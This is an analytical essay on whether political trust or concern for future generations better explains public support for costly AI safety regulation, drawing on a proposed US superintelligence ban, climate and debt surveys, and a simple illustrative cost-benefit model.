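# Trust versus values as explanations of public support for costly AI safety regulation

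## The question, and what each explanation predicts

Costly AI safety regulation means laws that limit how companies build or use artificial intelligence, that cost the public something now, and that lower the risk of serious harm later. Survey researchers have begun to ask who supports such laws and why. One explanation is that people accept the cost when they trust the government to deliver the benefit. The competing explanation is that they accept it when they care enough about the people who will live later. Researchers have studied the same question for longer in climate policy, where the cost of cutting emissions comes early and most of the benefit comes late.

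The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, is a concrete example of the choice. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill would pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Wilkins wrote in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) that the department would in effect issue permits to work on "advanced" AI, and that its head could redefine "advanced" as the technology changes.

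The permit alone burdens the labs, because it delays their products and gives the department complete access to their data centres and digital systems. Their customers wait longer for better models. In a statement against the bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, said a ban would put at risk the medical breakthroughs, scientific research, productivity gains and lower costs for families that more capable AI could bring. Taxpayers fund the new department. If foreign labs carry on regardless, the country also loses ground to them, and the sponsors want to limit that loss through international agreements.

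The beneficiaries are harder to identify. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors promise to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Some of the people this would protect are alive today and others are not yet born. None of them could ever be sure that the permit saved them, because if the permit system works, the harm never happens.

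### Terms and methods

A costly AI rule is a binding legal limit on AI development or use whose cost to the public is stated or obvious. The Sanders–Casar permit qualifies, and a milder Senate draft might too. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft's negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. Informal pressure does not qualify. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps since April 2026 amount to a de facto licensing regime, although an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licence. Nobody has told the public what that regime costs.

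Political trust is the belief that one's government and politicians are honest and competent and will do what they promise. *Governing for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2021) adds that a trusting person accepts being vulnerable to officials even when nobody is watching those officials. Trust in labs is the belief that the companies building advanced AI would keep it safe without being forced to. A person can have either kind of trust without the other.

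Perceived effectiveness is a person's confidence that a policy would deliver the promised benefit. Political trust contributes to it, but the two are distinct, since someone may think the government is honest and still doubt that any inspector can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

Concern for future generations is how much a person says they think and care about people not yet born. Fairbrother and colleagues measured it by asking how often respondents think about future people's lives and, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they care about those people's quality of life. Willingness to sacrifice is readiness to accept a lower standard of living so that future people live better. It can reflect trust as well as values, because a person who expects the government to waste the sacrifice has good reason to refuse it, however much they care.

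Researchers have three main tools for telling these influences apart. A regression uses one survey to estimate how support changes with each trait of the respondents while the other traits stay fixed. Researchers usually report the standardised coefficient, the change in an outcome that goes with a change of one standard deviation in a predictor, so that they can compare trust and concern on the same scale. A regression cannot show the direction of influence, since people who like a rule may come to think better of the government proposing it. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts or questions and compare their answers to measure the effect of the text. They might tell half the sample that a permit would delay new medicines by two years and tell the other half nothing about delay. This would show how the stated delay affects support, but researchers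 cannot randomly assign people a lifetime's trust in government. A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, such as who enforces the rule, what it costs and when the benefit comes. Its marginal mean is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, where 0.5 means indifference. This method is good for ranking the features of a rule but reveals little about the people choosing unless researchers compare groups. They do so to find an interaction, a difference in the effect of one factor (such as cost) between people who differ on another (such as trust).

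### Trust as a shortcut

Few voters can judge whether a federal review of an AI model would catch any problems. The trust-as-heuristic theory holds that people judge a policy they cannot assess by how much they trust those who propose it and carry it out. In *Why Trust Matters*, the political scientist Marc Hetherington used this theory to explain why American policy had moved to the right since the 1960s although the public had not become more conservative. He argued that people still liked the aims of progressive policies but had lost trust in the federal government, which has to carry most of them out.

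Trust does not affect support for everything a government does. Most people would welcome a government payment whether or not they trust the government. Rudolph and Evans (2005) argue in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending* that trust matters when a policy requires people to sacrifice something, which can be a principle as well as money. Higher government spending offends conservative principles more than liberal ones, so they expected trust to make more difference to conservatives' support, and found that it did. Rudolph tested the reverse case in *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts*. Tax cuts require an ideological sacrifice from liberals, and trust raised support for them only among liberals.

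The mirror-image result is the best evidence for the sacrifice condition, because a general fondness for government among trusting people could not explain it. Support for the Iraq war fits the same pattern. In an interview with Sides (2015), Hetherington and Rudolph described political trust as a willingness to give the government's policy ideas a chance, and reported that liberals who trusted the government under George W. Bush were much more likely to support the war. Conservatives already favoured military action, so supporting the war did not require them to sacrifice their principles.

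Tuxhorn and D'Attoma studied harder choices in *Trust in institutions* by asking survey respondents to work through a simulated government budget. Trusting liberals and trusting conservatives ended up with similar preferences on tax rises and spending cuts.

Unlike most of these policies, a costly AI rule mainly benefits people other than those who pay for it. Foreign aid is the nearest case. In *Trust in government and American public opinion toward foreign aid*, Macdonald (2025) argues that policies "activate" political trust when they bring costs and risks without clear, tangible benefits for the people paying. Voters can see a road their taxes built, but they have only the government's word that aid to foreigners does any good. Using national surveys, some of which questioned the same people more than once, Macdonald found that Americans with more political trust were more supportive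 of spending on aid. If the beneficiaries of an AI rule are not yet born, they are at least as remote as foreigners and cannot report how the money was spent.

Fairbrother and colleagues separate two ways trust could produce support for a policy of this kind. Trust may raise perceived effectiveness, which is the belief that the policy will do what its advocates claim. It may also raise willingness to sacrifice, because a person who is confident that somebody will benefit cares less about who that is. These effects could operate in parallel, or they could form a chain in which trust raises perceived effectiveness, which then raises willingness to sacrifice. Data can distinguish these possibilities, because in a chain perceived effectiveness should lose most of its statistical link with support once a researcher controls for willingness to sacrifice.

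Most of this evidence is correlational and comes from the United States, where political trust is partly partisan and therefore harder to interpret. Hetherington and Rudolph told Sides that when they surveyed a national sample in 2010, under Barack Obama, more than half of Republicans said they "never" trusted the government in Washington, while 2% said they trusted it most of the time. Democrats had been almost as distrustful in the last years of the Bush presidency. Answers to a trust question therefore reflect who is in office as well as any settled view of government. They also depend on which institution the question names, since respondents trusted particular agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, much more than "the government in Washington". A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have no record to judge, so people would have to base their opinion of it on something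 else, and the theory gives no firm guidance on what that would be.

### Values, and the economists' objection

Environmental psychologists explain public support by people's motives. Paul Stern and others treat altruistic values as the foundation of environmental commitment, including support for environmental laws. Related work looks at future orientation, the habit of giving weight to distant consequences. A person who scores high on either should accept a cost now for the sake of people they will never meet. This explanation also implies that a public that refuses to accept the cost does not care enough. The philosopher John Broome has said this about climate change, arguing that people are "just not moral enough".

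*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) objects that refusal to pay for climate policy is weak evidence of indifference to future people. The paper draws on Broome's own proposal that the present generation cut emissions and pay for it with public debt, so that future people bear the cost of a benefit that is mostly theirs. If that can bring the cost to living people down to zero, selfishness no longer explains why they do so little. The remaining explanation is doubt that the policies work, which the paper calls "effectiveness scepticism". People with this doubt would reject even a policy that cost them nothing, and moral appeals would not change their minds.

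The objection does not rule out values as an explanation. People who feel no concern for future generations have no reason to ask whether a policy would help those generations, and Fairbrother and colleagues accept that people sometimes doubt a policy's effectiveness because they already dislike it. But the objection does show that a survey measuring only concern, or only support, cannot distinguish people who don't care from people who care but doubt the policy would work.

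Economists have a further reason to expect reluctance, one that involves neither selfishness nor distrust. When they compare costs and benefits across generations, they discount later ones, giving them less weight the further off they are. One reason for discounting is pure impatience, which most economists and ethicists think a poor justification for imposing costs on descendants. A better reason is that if incomes keep rising, future people will be richer than the people now paying, and it seems unfair to ask the poorer to subsidise the richer. Fairbrother and colleagues give 1.3% a year as the discount rate in the Stern Review, a well-known British study of the economics of climate change. At that rate, a benefit of 2,000 that arrives in fifty years counts as about 1,050 today. At twice that rate, which someone expecting much faster growth might use, it counts as about 550.

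If ordinary people reason like this, those who expect richer descendants should be less willing to sacrifice. The trust-as-heuristic theory predicts the opposite. Trusting people think that institutions work, so they should expect both that living standards will rise and that sacrifices will pay off. Optimism and willingness to sacrifice would then be positively correlated. The sign of this correlation is enough to tell the two accounts apart.

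AI strengthens the economists' case, because anyone who accepts ITIF's list of coming gains has an extra reason to expect rich descendants, and so to let them look after themselves. But this argument holds only if the gains arrive, and a person who supports a permit because they fear a catastrophe doubts that they will.

### An illustrative model

A toy model helps to show how these explanations fit together and where they part. It is an illustration, and no study has estimated its numbers. Suppose that a person supports a costly AI rule if

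p × w × (1 − q) × H > c

Here p is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the government would make the rule work, and w is the weight they put on future people relative to themselves. Trust in labs, q, is read as the chance that the companies would prevent the harm unprompted, so 1 − q is the chance that the rule has something to prevent. H is the size of the harm without any safeguards, and c is what the rule costs the person now.

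Let H be 2,000, q 0.5, w 0.5, p 0.3 and c 200. The left-hand side comes to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 150. That is less than 200, so the person opposes the rule. There are several ways to change their mind:

- Raise confidence in the government's ability to make the rule work from 0.3 to 0.5, and the expected benefit becomes 250.
- Raise the weight on future people from 0.5 to 0.8, and it becomes 240.
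- Lower trust in labs from 0.5 to 0.2, and it is again 240.

Any one of these three changes is enough to lead someone to support the regulation. A poll that records only "support" would not distinguish between three people who had each changed in a different way, but a campaigner would need a different message to win over more people like each of them.

The formula also implies that trust in government makes the rule look more useful, while trust in labs makes it look less necessary. These effects can cancel out in surveys, because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. Fairbrother and colleagues found that trust in parliament, business, the news media and universities was positively correlated in all four countries they studied. If the person in the example had 0.2 more of both kinds of trust, p would be 0.5 and q would be 0.7, and the expected benefit would still be 0.5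 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 2,000 = 150. A researcher who asked about trust in general would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that trust is irrelevant.

Trust should also matter more as the cost rises, at least up to a point. With w and q at 0.5, a person supports the regulation only if p exceeds c/500. In a low-trust group, values of p might be spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, and in a high-trust group, from 0.4 to 1.

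| Cost of the rule (c) | Confidence needed (p) | Low-trust group in favour | High-trust group in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 83% | 100% | 17 points |
| 200 | 0.4 | 33% | 100% | 67 points |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0% | 33% | 33 points |

When the rule costs almost nothing, nearly everyone supports it, so trust makes little difference. At a moderate cost, trusting people are more likely to support it than distrustful people. At a very high cost, trust makes less difference again because even trusting people stop supporting the rule. An experiment that compared only the two most expensive versions would find that trust matters less as the cost rises, and its designers might think they had refuted the theory.

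The gap in the table widens because respondents have to answer yes or no. If they instead gave a score that tracked the expected benefit minus the cost, a higher cost would lower everyone's score by the same amount, and trust and cost would not interact. Rudolph and Evans, however, argue that being asked to sacrifice something makes people consult their trust. An interaction between cost and trust on a graded scale would therefore be better evidence for their heuristic theory than the same interaction in yes-or-no answers. How much weight people give to future people also divides a sample more sharply once a rule has a real cost, so a study should test both interactions.

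Finally, trust and values should reinforce each other, because the formula multiplies them. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 90 to the expected benefit when p is 0.3 and 150 when p is 0.5. If a person has no confidence in the government or no concern for the future, the expected benefit is zero, however strong the other attitude is. If researchers instead find little interaction between trust and concern, then people are not weighing policies in this way, and each attitude affects support separately.

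The model leaves out a lot. For example, it treats all the harm as falling on future people, but someone who expects disaster within a decade could support requiring a permit without caring about future generations. It also treats p and q as independent, but trustworthy companies might be the most likely to obey the rule, which would make it work better.

### Why distrust might raise support

The most serious challenge to the trust explanation comes from economic research on regulation in general. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) starts from the fact that countries where people distrust one another regulate business more heavily. It also finds that people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention, whereas the heuristic theory predicts that they would want less.

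Their explanation is a model in which families raise children to be either civic or uncivic. As adults, they can all start a business, which produces an output between 0 and 1 for its owner. Uncivic owners also harm everyone else, by polluting or cheating, and this harm (e) is greater than any business's output. The public then votes on whether officials should control who may open a business. The officials come from the same population as the owners. Civic officials refuse all entry as a precaution, while uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe of one half, the amount that earns them the most.

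Suppose that everyone is uncivic and that e is 1.5. Without regulation, every business opens, and the average result for society is 0.5 − 1.5, or −1. With regulation, every official takes bribes, but only owners whose output exceeds one half can afford the bribe. Half the businesses never open, which halves the harm and improves the result to about −0.38. Corrupt regulation is therefore better than none, or as Aghion and colleagues write, "Government is bad, but business is worse." In a society where everyone is civic, businesses do no harm and nobody wants regulation. Both situations sustain themselves, because the next generation learns from heavy and corrupt regulation that civic behaviour is not worthwhile.

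Across 57 countries, differences in distrust account for about a third of the variation in how many steps the law requires to open a business. Because that pattern doesn't show what citizens want, Aghion and colleagues also examined individual answers in the World Values Survey, comparing people within the same country and controlling for age, gender, education and income. People with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for the government taking more responsibility. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one, compared with about 3 points for those who distrusted the government.

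Distrust of companies thus accounts for most of the effect, which fits the illustrative model as a low q. The conflict is over p, because the heuristic theory implies that people who distrust civil servants should want less from the state, while Aghion and colleagues found either no difference or a slight tendency to want more. Their model can explain this, because a bad regulator still blocks some of the harm and so confidence in the rule never falls to zero. Suppose that a thoroughly distrustful person puts p at 0.5, because even a corrupt permit system stops half the danger, and puts q at 0.1. With w, H and c as before, the expected benefit is 450, and the person supports the rule. For a thoroughly trusting person, with both p and q at 0.9, the expected benefit is 90, and the person opposes the rule.

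How far this carries over to AI depends on whether a bad regulator would still prevent some of the harm. Officials need no skill to shut out half of all would-be shopkeepers by demanding bribes, but they do need skill to identify a dangerous AI model. An incompetent department might approve that model and hold up harmless ones. A blanket pause is closer to the shopkeeper case, since it requires little of officials beyond stopping everyone. Distrustful people might therefore prefer a ban to a licence. Neither side of the argument has made this prediction, and a conjoint experiment could easily test it.

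The study has considerable limits. The link between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries, which Aghion and colleagues attribute partly to post-communist states that had not yet settled into either pattern. They also had no outside event that shifted trust without affecting regulation, and they say one would be hard to find, so the direction of cause remains a matter of interpretation. In their model, trust shapes regulation and regulation also erodes trust. The survey regressions entered distrust of companies and distrust of civil servants separately. Since the two often go together, some of the apparent effect of distrusting the government may come from distrust of business.

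The largest gap in the evidence on costly AI rules is that the survey questions left out the cost. They asked about competition, government responsibility and planning in the abstract, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing more government. Rudolph and Evans would not expect trust in government to have much effect under those conditions. Both sides could be right if distrust of companies creates a wish for regulation and distrust of government weakens that wish once people face the cost. To find out, researchers need to measure the two kinds of trust separately in the same people and ask them about a rule with its cost stated.

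## Climate and debt surveys that compare trust with concern for future people

In 2019 Fairbrother and colleagues tested both explanations in a single survey of people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. They measured respondents' political trust, their concern for future generations, and their support for policies that burden people alive today to benefit people not yet born. Trust predicted support more strongly than concern did, but the difference was modest and depended on which answers count as concern. Other climate surveys suggest that neither attitude matters as much as whether people think a policy is fair and effective.

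### The survey in four countries

The polling firm Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,084 people in Sweden, 1,298 in Spain, 1,176 in South Korea and 1,165 in China. Fairbrother and colleagues chose countries that differed in culture and, they expected, in political trust, because a pattern found in all four would be unlikely to be specific to one country. Average trust in parliament, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 7.6 in China, 4.5 in Sweden, 4.3 in Spain and 3.0 in South Korea.

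After the two questions about concern, respondents rated their willingness to sacrifice on a scale from 0 to 10. Each respondent then rated one randomly selected policy to reduce either global warming or the national debt. Respondents read that the policy would benefit future people but have costs "in the shorter term for people alive today". Some versions of the question gave no method, while others specified higher taxes, more research on new technologies (for warming) or spending cuts (for debt).

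The debt questions were a check on the climate questions. In many countries, climate policy is more popular on the left and debt reduction is somewhat more popular on the right. People who think global warming is a hoax also have no reason to think the same of the national debt. If trust predicted support for both kinds of policy, neither left-wing sympathies nor doubts about climate science could easily explain the link.

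The table gives the standardised coefficients for political trust and concern, in points on the 0–10 scale. The regressions control for the other attitude and the respondent's age, sex, education, income, children and country.

| Outcome | Political trust | Concern for future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Support, all policies | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Support, global warming policies | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Support, debt policies | 0.74 | 0.58 |
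| Perceived effectiveness | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Willingness to sacrifice | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Mentioning higher taxes lowered support by 0.80 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust was associated with an almost equally large increase in support.

Trust is much more strongly related to perceived effectiveness than concern for future people is, but concern is more strongly related to willingness to sacrifice. Overall, trust still predicts support better than values do, because perceived effectiveness is the stronger predictor of support. When Fairbrother and colleagues used perceived effectiveness and willingness together to predict support, the coefficients were 1.06 and 0.69, respectively.

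Adding willingness to the regression lowered the coefficient on perceived effectiveness only from 1.26 to 1.06, so the two mostly link trust to support separately. The coefficient on trust fell from 0.71 to 0.28 when perceived effectiveness was added, and to 0.21 when willingness was added as well. Trust thus seems to raise support mostly by leading people to believe that the policy will work.

But that belief is partly a result of liking the policy. Adding perceived effectiveness also lowered the coefficient on concern from 0.52 to 0.31, although in the theory concern acts only through willingness. People who care about the future may want to believe that a policy will help. In an earlier working paper on the same data, Fairbrother and colleagues found direct evidence of this kind of spillover. Respondents who had been rating a tax policy were afterwards less confident in government action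 in general, including action unrelated to tax. If disliking a policy lowers confidence in it, the regressions overstate how much of trust's influence passes through confidence.

The illustrative model multiplies confidence in the government by concern for the future, so each should greatly strengthen the other's effect on support. In the survey, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust raised the coefficient on concern only from 0.53 to 0.60, and when Fairbrother and colleagues analyzed each country separately, they found the interaction only in China. Most people seem to add the two considerations, so a campaign could gain support by raising either one, even among people who are low on the other.

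### Goals achieved and policies announced

Fairbrother and colleagues describe their key results as observational, but the survey also included an experiment. All respondents rated how confident they were that the lives of future generations would improve under one of two randomly assigned scenarios. In one, the government had succeeded in reducing global warming or the debt. In the other, it had only said that it was introducing policies to do so. Confidence was 0.59 points lower in the second scenario. The gap appeared in Sweden, Spain and South Korea but not in China.

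The experiment separates two doubts that the model's p combines. A person may doubt that the government will reach its goal, or that reaching it would do future people much good. The first form of the question removes the first doubt, so the difference in answers between the forms measures that doubt.

People can doubt that a policy will work without distrusting their government. A Spaniard could trust parliament completely and still think that Spain alone cannot stop global warming. The announced policies were also unspecified, and some respondents may have rated them lower because they were vague. If distrust were the main reason for the gap, it should be wider among distrustful people, but the only interaction with trust that Fairbrother and colleagues report for this question is with the mention of taxes. An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with 0.81 points more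 confidence in policies that did not mention taxes and 1.13 points more in those that did. This pattern held in every country except Sweden.

The tax result fits Rudolph and Evans's argument about sacrifice, but it concerns confidence in the policy rather than support for it. No interaction between trust and the randomly assigned versions had a consistent effect on support across the four countries. Mentioning a tax is also a crude way to vary cost. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) have since argued that support depends on what people think a policy's net cost will be.

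The survey also tested the economists' prediction that people who expect richer descendants will sacrifice less for them. In all four countries, people who expected living standards to rise were instead more willing to sacrifice. They were also more trusting and more concerned about future generations. In China, 83% of respondents expected living standards to rise, as did 52% in South Korea, compared with 29% in Sweden and 23% in Spain.

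So ordinary people do not, on the whole, discount the future the way economists do. The evidence that trust explains their optimism is weaker. Optimism still predicted willingness when trust was held fixed (coefficient 0.15), and it no longer predicted support for climate policies once the regression included perceived effectiveness and willingness. A generally cheerful outlook could produce much the same pattern.

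### How secure is trust's lead?

An attitude that is measured poorly looks less important than it is. Fairbrother and colleagues measured trust with one question and concern with two, and they warn that measurement error may affect the comparison. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. If two predictors are nearly uncorrelated, dividing each standardised coefficient by the square root of its measure's reliability gives a rough estimate of the coefficient a perfect measure would have produced. Trust and concern are close enough to uncorrelated for this method, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.23 depending on the country.

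Suppose that the reliability of the concern measure is 0.5 and that of the trust measure is 0.9. The corrected coefficients are then

- for concern, 0.52 / √0.5 ≈ 0.74
- for trust, 0.71 / √0.9 ≈ 0.75

Trust's lead has vanished, and a slightly worse measure of concern would reverse it.

Those reliabilities are assumptions, and the survey gives some reason to doubt them. The two concern questions correlated at between 0.48 and 0.71, which implies a reliability of about 0.65 to 0.83 under the usual formula for a two-question index. If trust were measured perfectly, concern could overtake it only if concern's reliability were below about 0.54. Trust was measured with only one question, probably less reliably than concern, in which case correcting for measurement error would widen trust's lead. This reasoning covers only random error. If many people exaggerate how much they care about future people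 because indifference sounds bad, they will do so on both questions, and their answers will correlate even though they measure concern badly.

The choice of what to call concern makes a bigger difference. In the working paper, Fairbrother and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice as a third measure of concern and combined trust in parliament with trust in business, the news media and universities. With the countries pooled, the two indices predicted support "about equally". The separate countries disagreed:

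| Country | Concern, including willingness to sacrifice | Trust in four institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Spain | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| South Korea | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| China | 0.43 | 0.76 |

Concern clearly matters more than trust in Spain, and the reverse is true in China. The later article reports similar results whether it measures trust in parliament alone or in all four institutions, so the articles' headline findings probably differ because they treat willingness differently.

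There are reasons both to count willingness to sacrifice for future people as part of concern and to leave it out. In the working paper, willingness correlated with trust more closely than the other two concern questions did, which suggests that people answer it partly by judging whether a sacrifice would achieve anything. Counting it as a value therefore attributes some of trust's influence to values. But concern predicts willingness much better than trust does (0.76 against 0.49), so leaving it out of the concern measure removes the answer that most clearly reflects people's values. The fair conclusion is that trust matters at least as much as concern when concern means thinking and caring about future people, and about equally when concern also includes being ready to give something up for them.

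Fairbrother and colleagues also did not measure party or ideology. People trust parliament more when their own side is in power, and their side may favour the policy for other reasons, so the link between trust and support could partly reflect partisanship. The debt questions provide some evidence against this. If a left-wing bias had inflated trust's coefficient for climate policy, it should have shrunk the coefficient for debt policy, but the debt coefficient was if anything larger.

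Studies that did measure ideology mostly support the trust explanation. Fairbrother (2016) analyzed two international surveys and found that trust predicted support for environmental protection more strongly than left-right ideology did, and more consistently across countries. *Understanding the resistance to carbon taxes* (Ewald, Sterner and Sterner, 2022) compared the general public with people who had protested against fuel taxes. Political orientation, education and living in the countryside all correlated with opinions on carbon taxes in both groups, but trust in government stood out.

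Using the 2016 European Social Survey, Kulin (2020) found that nationalist attitudes influenced opposition to fossil fuel taxes more than left-right ideology, environmental values or political trust did. This matters for AI because a binding limit may reduce a country's advantage over others. A nationalist could trust the government and care about future generations but still oppose a limit that would let a foreign competitor get ahead.

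The samples also limit the findings. Respondents came from online panels, and nobody in the Chinese sample was over 50. The share with some education beyond secondary school ranged from 50% in Sweden to 86% in China. These respondents may find it easier than other people to form separate views of a policy's purpose, its cost and the government behind it. Only experiments that try to change trust can show whether more trust would cause more support.

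### When the benefits are guaranteed

Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, took trust out of the decision altogether. Between 2013 and 2015 they put questions to nearly 10,000 adults in Britain through a face-to-face government survey with a random sample. Some respondents chose between three health policies, each with the same cost and a stated number of lives saved:

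- Policy A would save 3 million lives in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's.
- Policy B would save none in their own generation and 3 million in each of the next two.
- Policy C would save 2 million in each generation or, in a second version, 1 million, 2 million and 3 million.

Other respondents faced the same choice with floods in place of deaths. Only 13% to 23% chose Policy A to save lives, and 29% to 32% chose it to prevent floods. Policy C was the most popular every time. More than a fifth of respondents chose Policy B, which would not benefit their own generation. Graham and colleagues used a 3.5% discount rate to represent standard economic practice. At that rate, Policy A is worth nearly three times as much as Policy B.

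This is good evidence that most people value future generations, and it is more consistent with the four-country survey than it first appears. Graham and colleagues told respondents exactly how many lives each policy would save, which is equivalent to setting p at 1 in the illustrative model. Fairbrother and colleagues left the benefits uncertain, and many of their respondents doubted that the benefits would arrive. People who would support a policy that is certain to help future generations can still be reluctant when the benefits depend on a government.

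A value that nearly everyone shares also cannot explain why people disagree. A regression coefficient shows how well differences in concern predict differences in support. If most people care, those differences may be small even though people consider the policy only because they care. In the four-country survey, 54% of respondents in South Korea, 74% in Sweden, 83% in Spain and 95% in China rated their care for future people at 5 or more out of 10. Concern could therefore be necessary for public support, with trust determining which of the people who care will back a particular policy.

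The British result also has limits. All three policies cost the same, so respondents didn't have to pay more to favor future generations. The beneficiaries were "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation", wording that encourages people to think of their families. Answers change when the people saved are anonymous. Graham and colleagues cite an American study in which the typical respondent treated one life saved today as equal to 45 lives saved in a hundred years. A survey about AI could therefore find that the public cares a great deal or very little about future people, depending on whether it mentions grandchildren or people in the next century.

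### Fairness, effectiveness and personal cost

*Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* (2019) summarises a study by Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin, which also used European Social Survey data, to examine attitudes to fossil fuel taxes in 23 countries. Three-quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Political trust varied between countries much more than beliefs about the climate did. In Poland and Spain, where trust was low, even people who believed in climate change did not support the taxes.

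The study compares trust with belief in climate change, not with concern for future people. A Pole who accepts climate science may or may not care what happens after 2100. The study does show that a public can believe a warning and still oppose the policies meant to address it.

Trust and values both correlate less strongly with support for climate taxes and laws than several other factors do. A meta-analysis compared fifteen possible influences on support, using 89 datasets from 33 countries with 119,465 participants. Perceived fairness had the strongest correlation with support (0.65), followed by perceived effectiveness (0.54) and worry about climate change (0.48). The correlations for altruistic and environmental values (0.26) and trust (0.23) were too close to rank one above the other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, which is about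 42% for fairness, 29% for effectiveness, 7% for values and 5% for trust.

The correlation between trust and support varied widely by type of trust and by region. It was 0.43 for trust in the bodies that carry out policy, such as the courts and the civil service, and 0.21 for trust in political institutions such as parties and the government. A question about parliament, like the one in the four-country survey, may therefore miss the kind of trust that matters most. Trust correlated with support at 0.54 in Asian samples and 0.19 in European ones, while values correlated with it at 0.07 in Asia and 0.28 in Europe. Values were thus the somewhat stronger predictor in Europe and trust the much stronger one in Asia, much like the contrast between Spain and China in the working paper. These regional comparisons were exploratory, and general altruism is only a rough proxy for concern about future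 generations, but the differences are a good reason not to assume that a result from one continent applies to another.

Support also correlated more strongly with perceived effectiveness for regulations (0.73) than for economic policies such as taxes (0.49), and the same was true of perceived fairness (0.78 and 0.57). Since a costly AI rule is a regulation, public support for it may depend more on whether people expect it to work than support for a carbon tax does.

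Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, measured many of these influences in the same people, which a meta-analysis of separate correlations cannot do. They surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries about three policies: a programme of green infrastructure, a carbon tax that would fund cash payments to households, and a ban on cars with combustion engines. Beliefs and personal characteristics together accounted for 70% of the variation in support. The belief that one's own household would lose accounted for the largest share, 14.5%. The belief that the policies would cut emissions accounted for 14.0%, the belief that they would cut pollution for 10.1% and the belief that poorer people would lose for 8.3%. Worry about the consequences of climate change accounted for 4.2%, and trust in the government for 1.6%.

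If trust works by making people think a policy will succeed, a ranking like this somewhat understates its influence. A regression that includes both trust and perceived effectiveness will give much of the credit to perceived effectiveness, as happened in the four-country survey. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues averaged over every order in which the influences could enter the calculation, which gave trust some credit for its overlap with other beliefs. Trust's share was still tiny. Either trust has less effect on perceived effectiveness than the four-country survey implies, or most of what makes people think a climate policy will work has little to do with the government.

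In the same data, by contrast, thinking a policy fair and supporting it correlated at 0.89, so the two questions may be measuring nearly the same thing. Someone who dislikes a carbon tax for any reason is likely to call it unfair. The separate beliefs about who would lose are more informative, because people can hold them before deciding whether they like the policy. The illustrative model omits these beliefs, since it includes what a rule costs the respondent but not what it costs anyone else. A person might be sure that an AI permit would work and cost them nothing, yet still oppose it because it would burden small firms while the largest labs could afford it.

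To see which beliefs could change people's minds, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to watch a short video about the effects of climate change in their country, a video about how the three policies work, both, or neither. The climate video made people more likely to donate to a reforestation charity and sign a petition for climate action, but it hardly changed their views on the policies. The policy video, which covered the policies' likely effects on emissions and on rich and poor households, raised support for them. People can apparently gain confidence in a policy by learning how it works, without first coming to trust the government that would run it.

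## Climate experiments that change the cost, timing or author of a policy

If trust works as a shortcut, it should matter most when a promise is risky. Trusting and distrustful people should like a policy about equally when it looks free, quick and certain, but distrustful people should turn against it more when it looks costly, slow or uncertain. Researchers can test this by randomly varying the cost, timing and certainty in the policy's description. A general fondness for climate policy would instead raise support for every version alike.

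Experiments in which people rate one policy at a time support the prediction in the United States and four European countries, but conjoint experiments in Germany and Finland mostly do not. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a choice between two proposals cannot show that someone dislikes both.

### Naming the cost

*How do Europeans want to fight climate change?* (Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin, 2025) tested the prediction on 6,119 people in Sweden, Spain, Germany and Poland in mid-2021. The survey covered 16 policies, including taxes, bans, regulations and subsidies, using 38 wordings. Each respondent rated one randomly selected wording of each policy on a seven-point scale. Some wordings drew attention to a cost that people might otherwise overlook, such as the higher price of a product that must meet an efficiency standard. Others mentioned the taxes that would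 pay for a spending programme.

The trust scale combined nine questions about the country's politicians, including whether they tell the truth, do what they say they will and are competent. Its reliability was 0.91, so it is probably a much better measure than the single question about parliament in the earlier survey of Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Trust was low, and the most common answer to whether politicians tell the truth was "not at all".

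Support for a policy was about a third of a point lower when the wording mentioned a cost, and most of the drop came from distrustful people. People with high trust supported the costly versions almost as much as the others. Trust made little difference when the wording mentioned no cost. This interaction between trust and cost appeared in all four countries. The main result also held when Fairbrother and colleagues controlled for left-right ideology, nationalist attitudes and support for populist-nationalist parties, which the earlier survey had not measured.

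The interaction is good evidence for the heuristic theory because respondents answered on a graded scale. It suggests that a visible cost makes people rely on their trust, as Rudolph and Evans argued.

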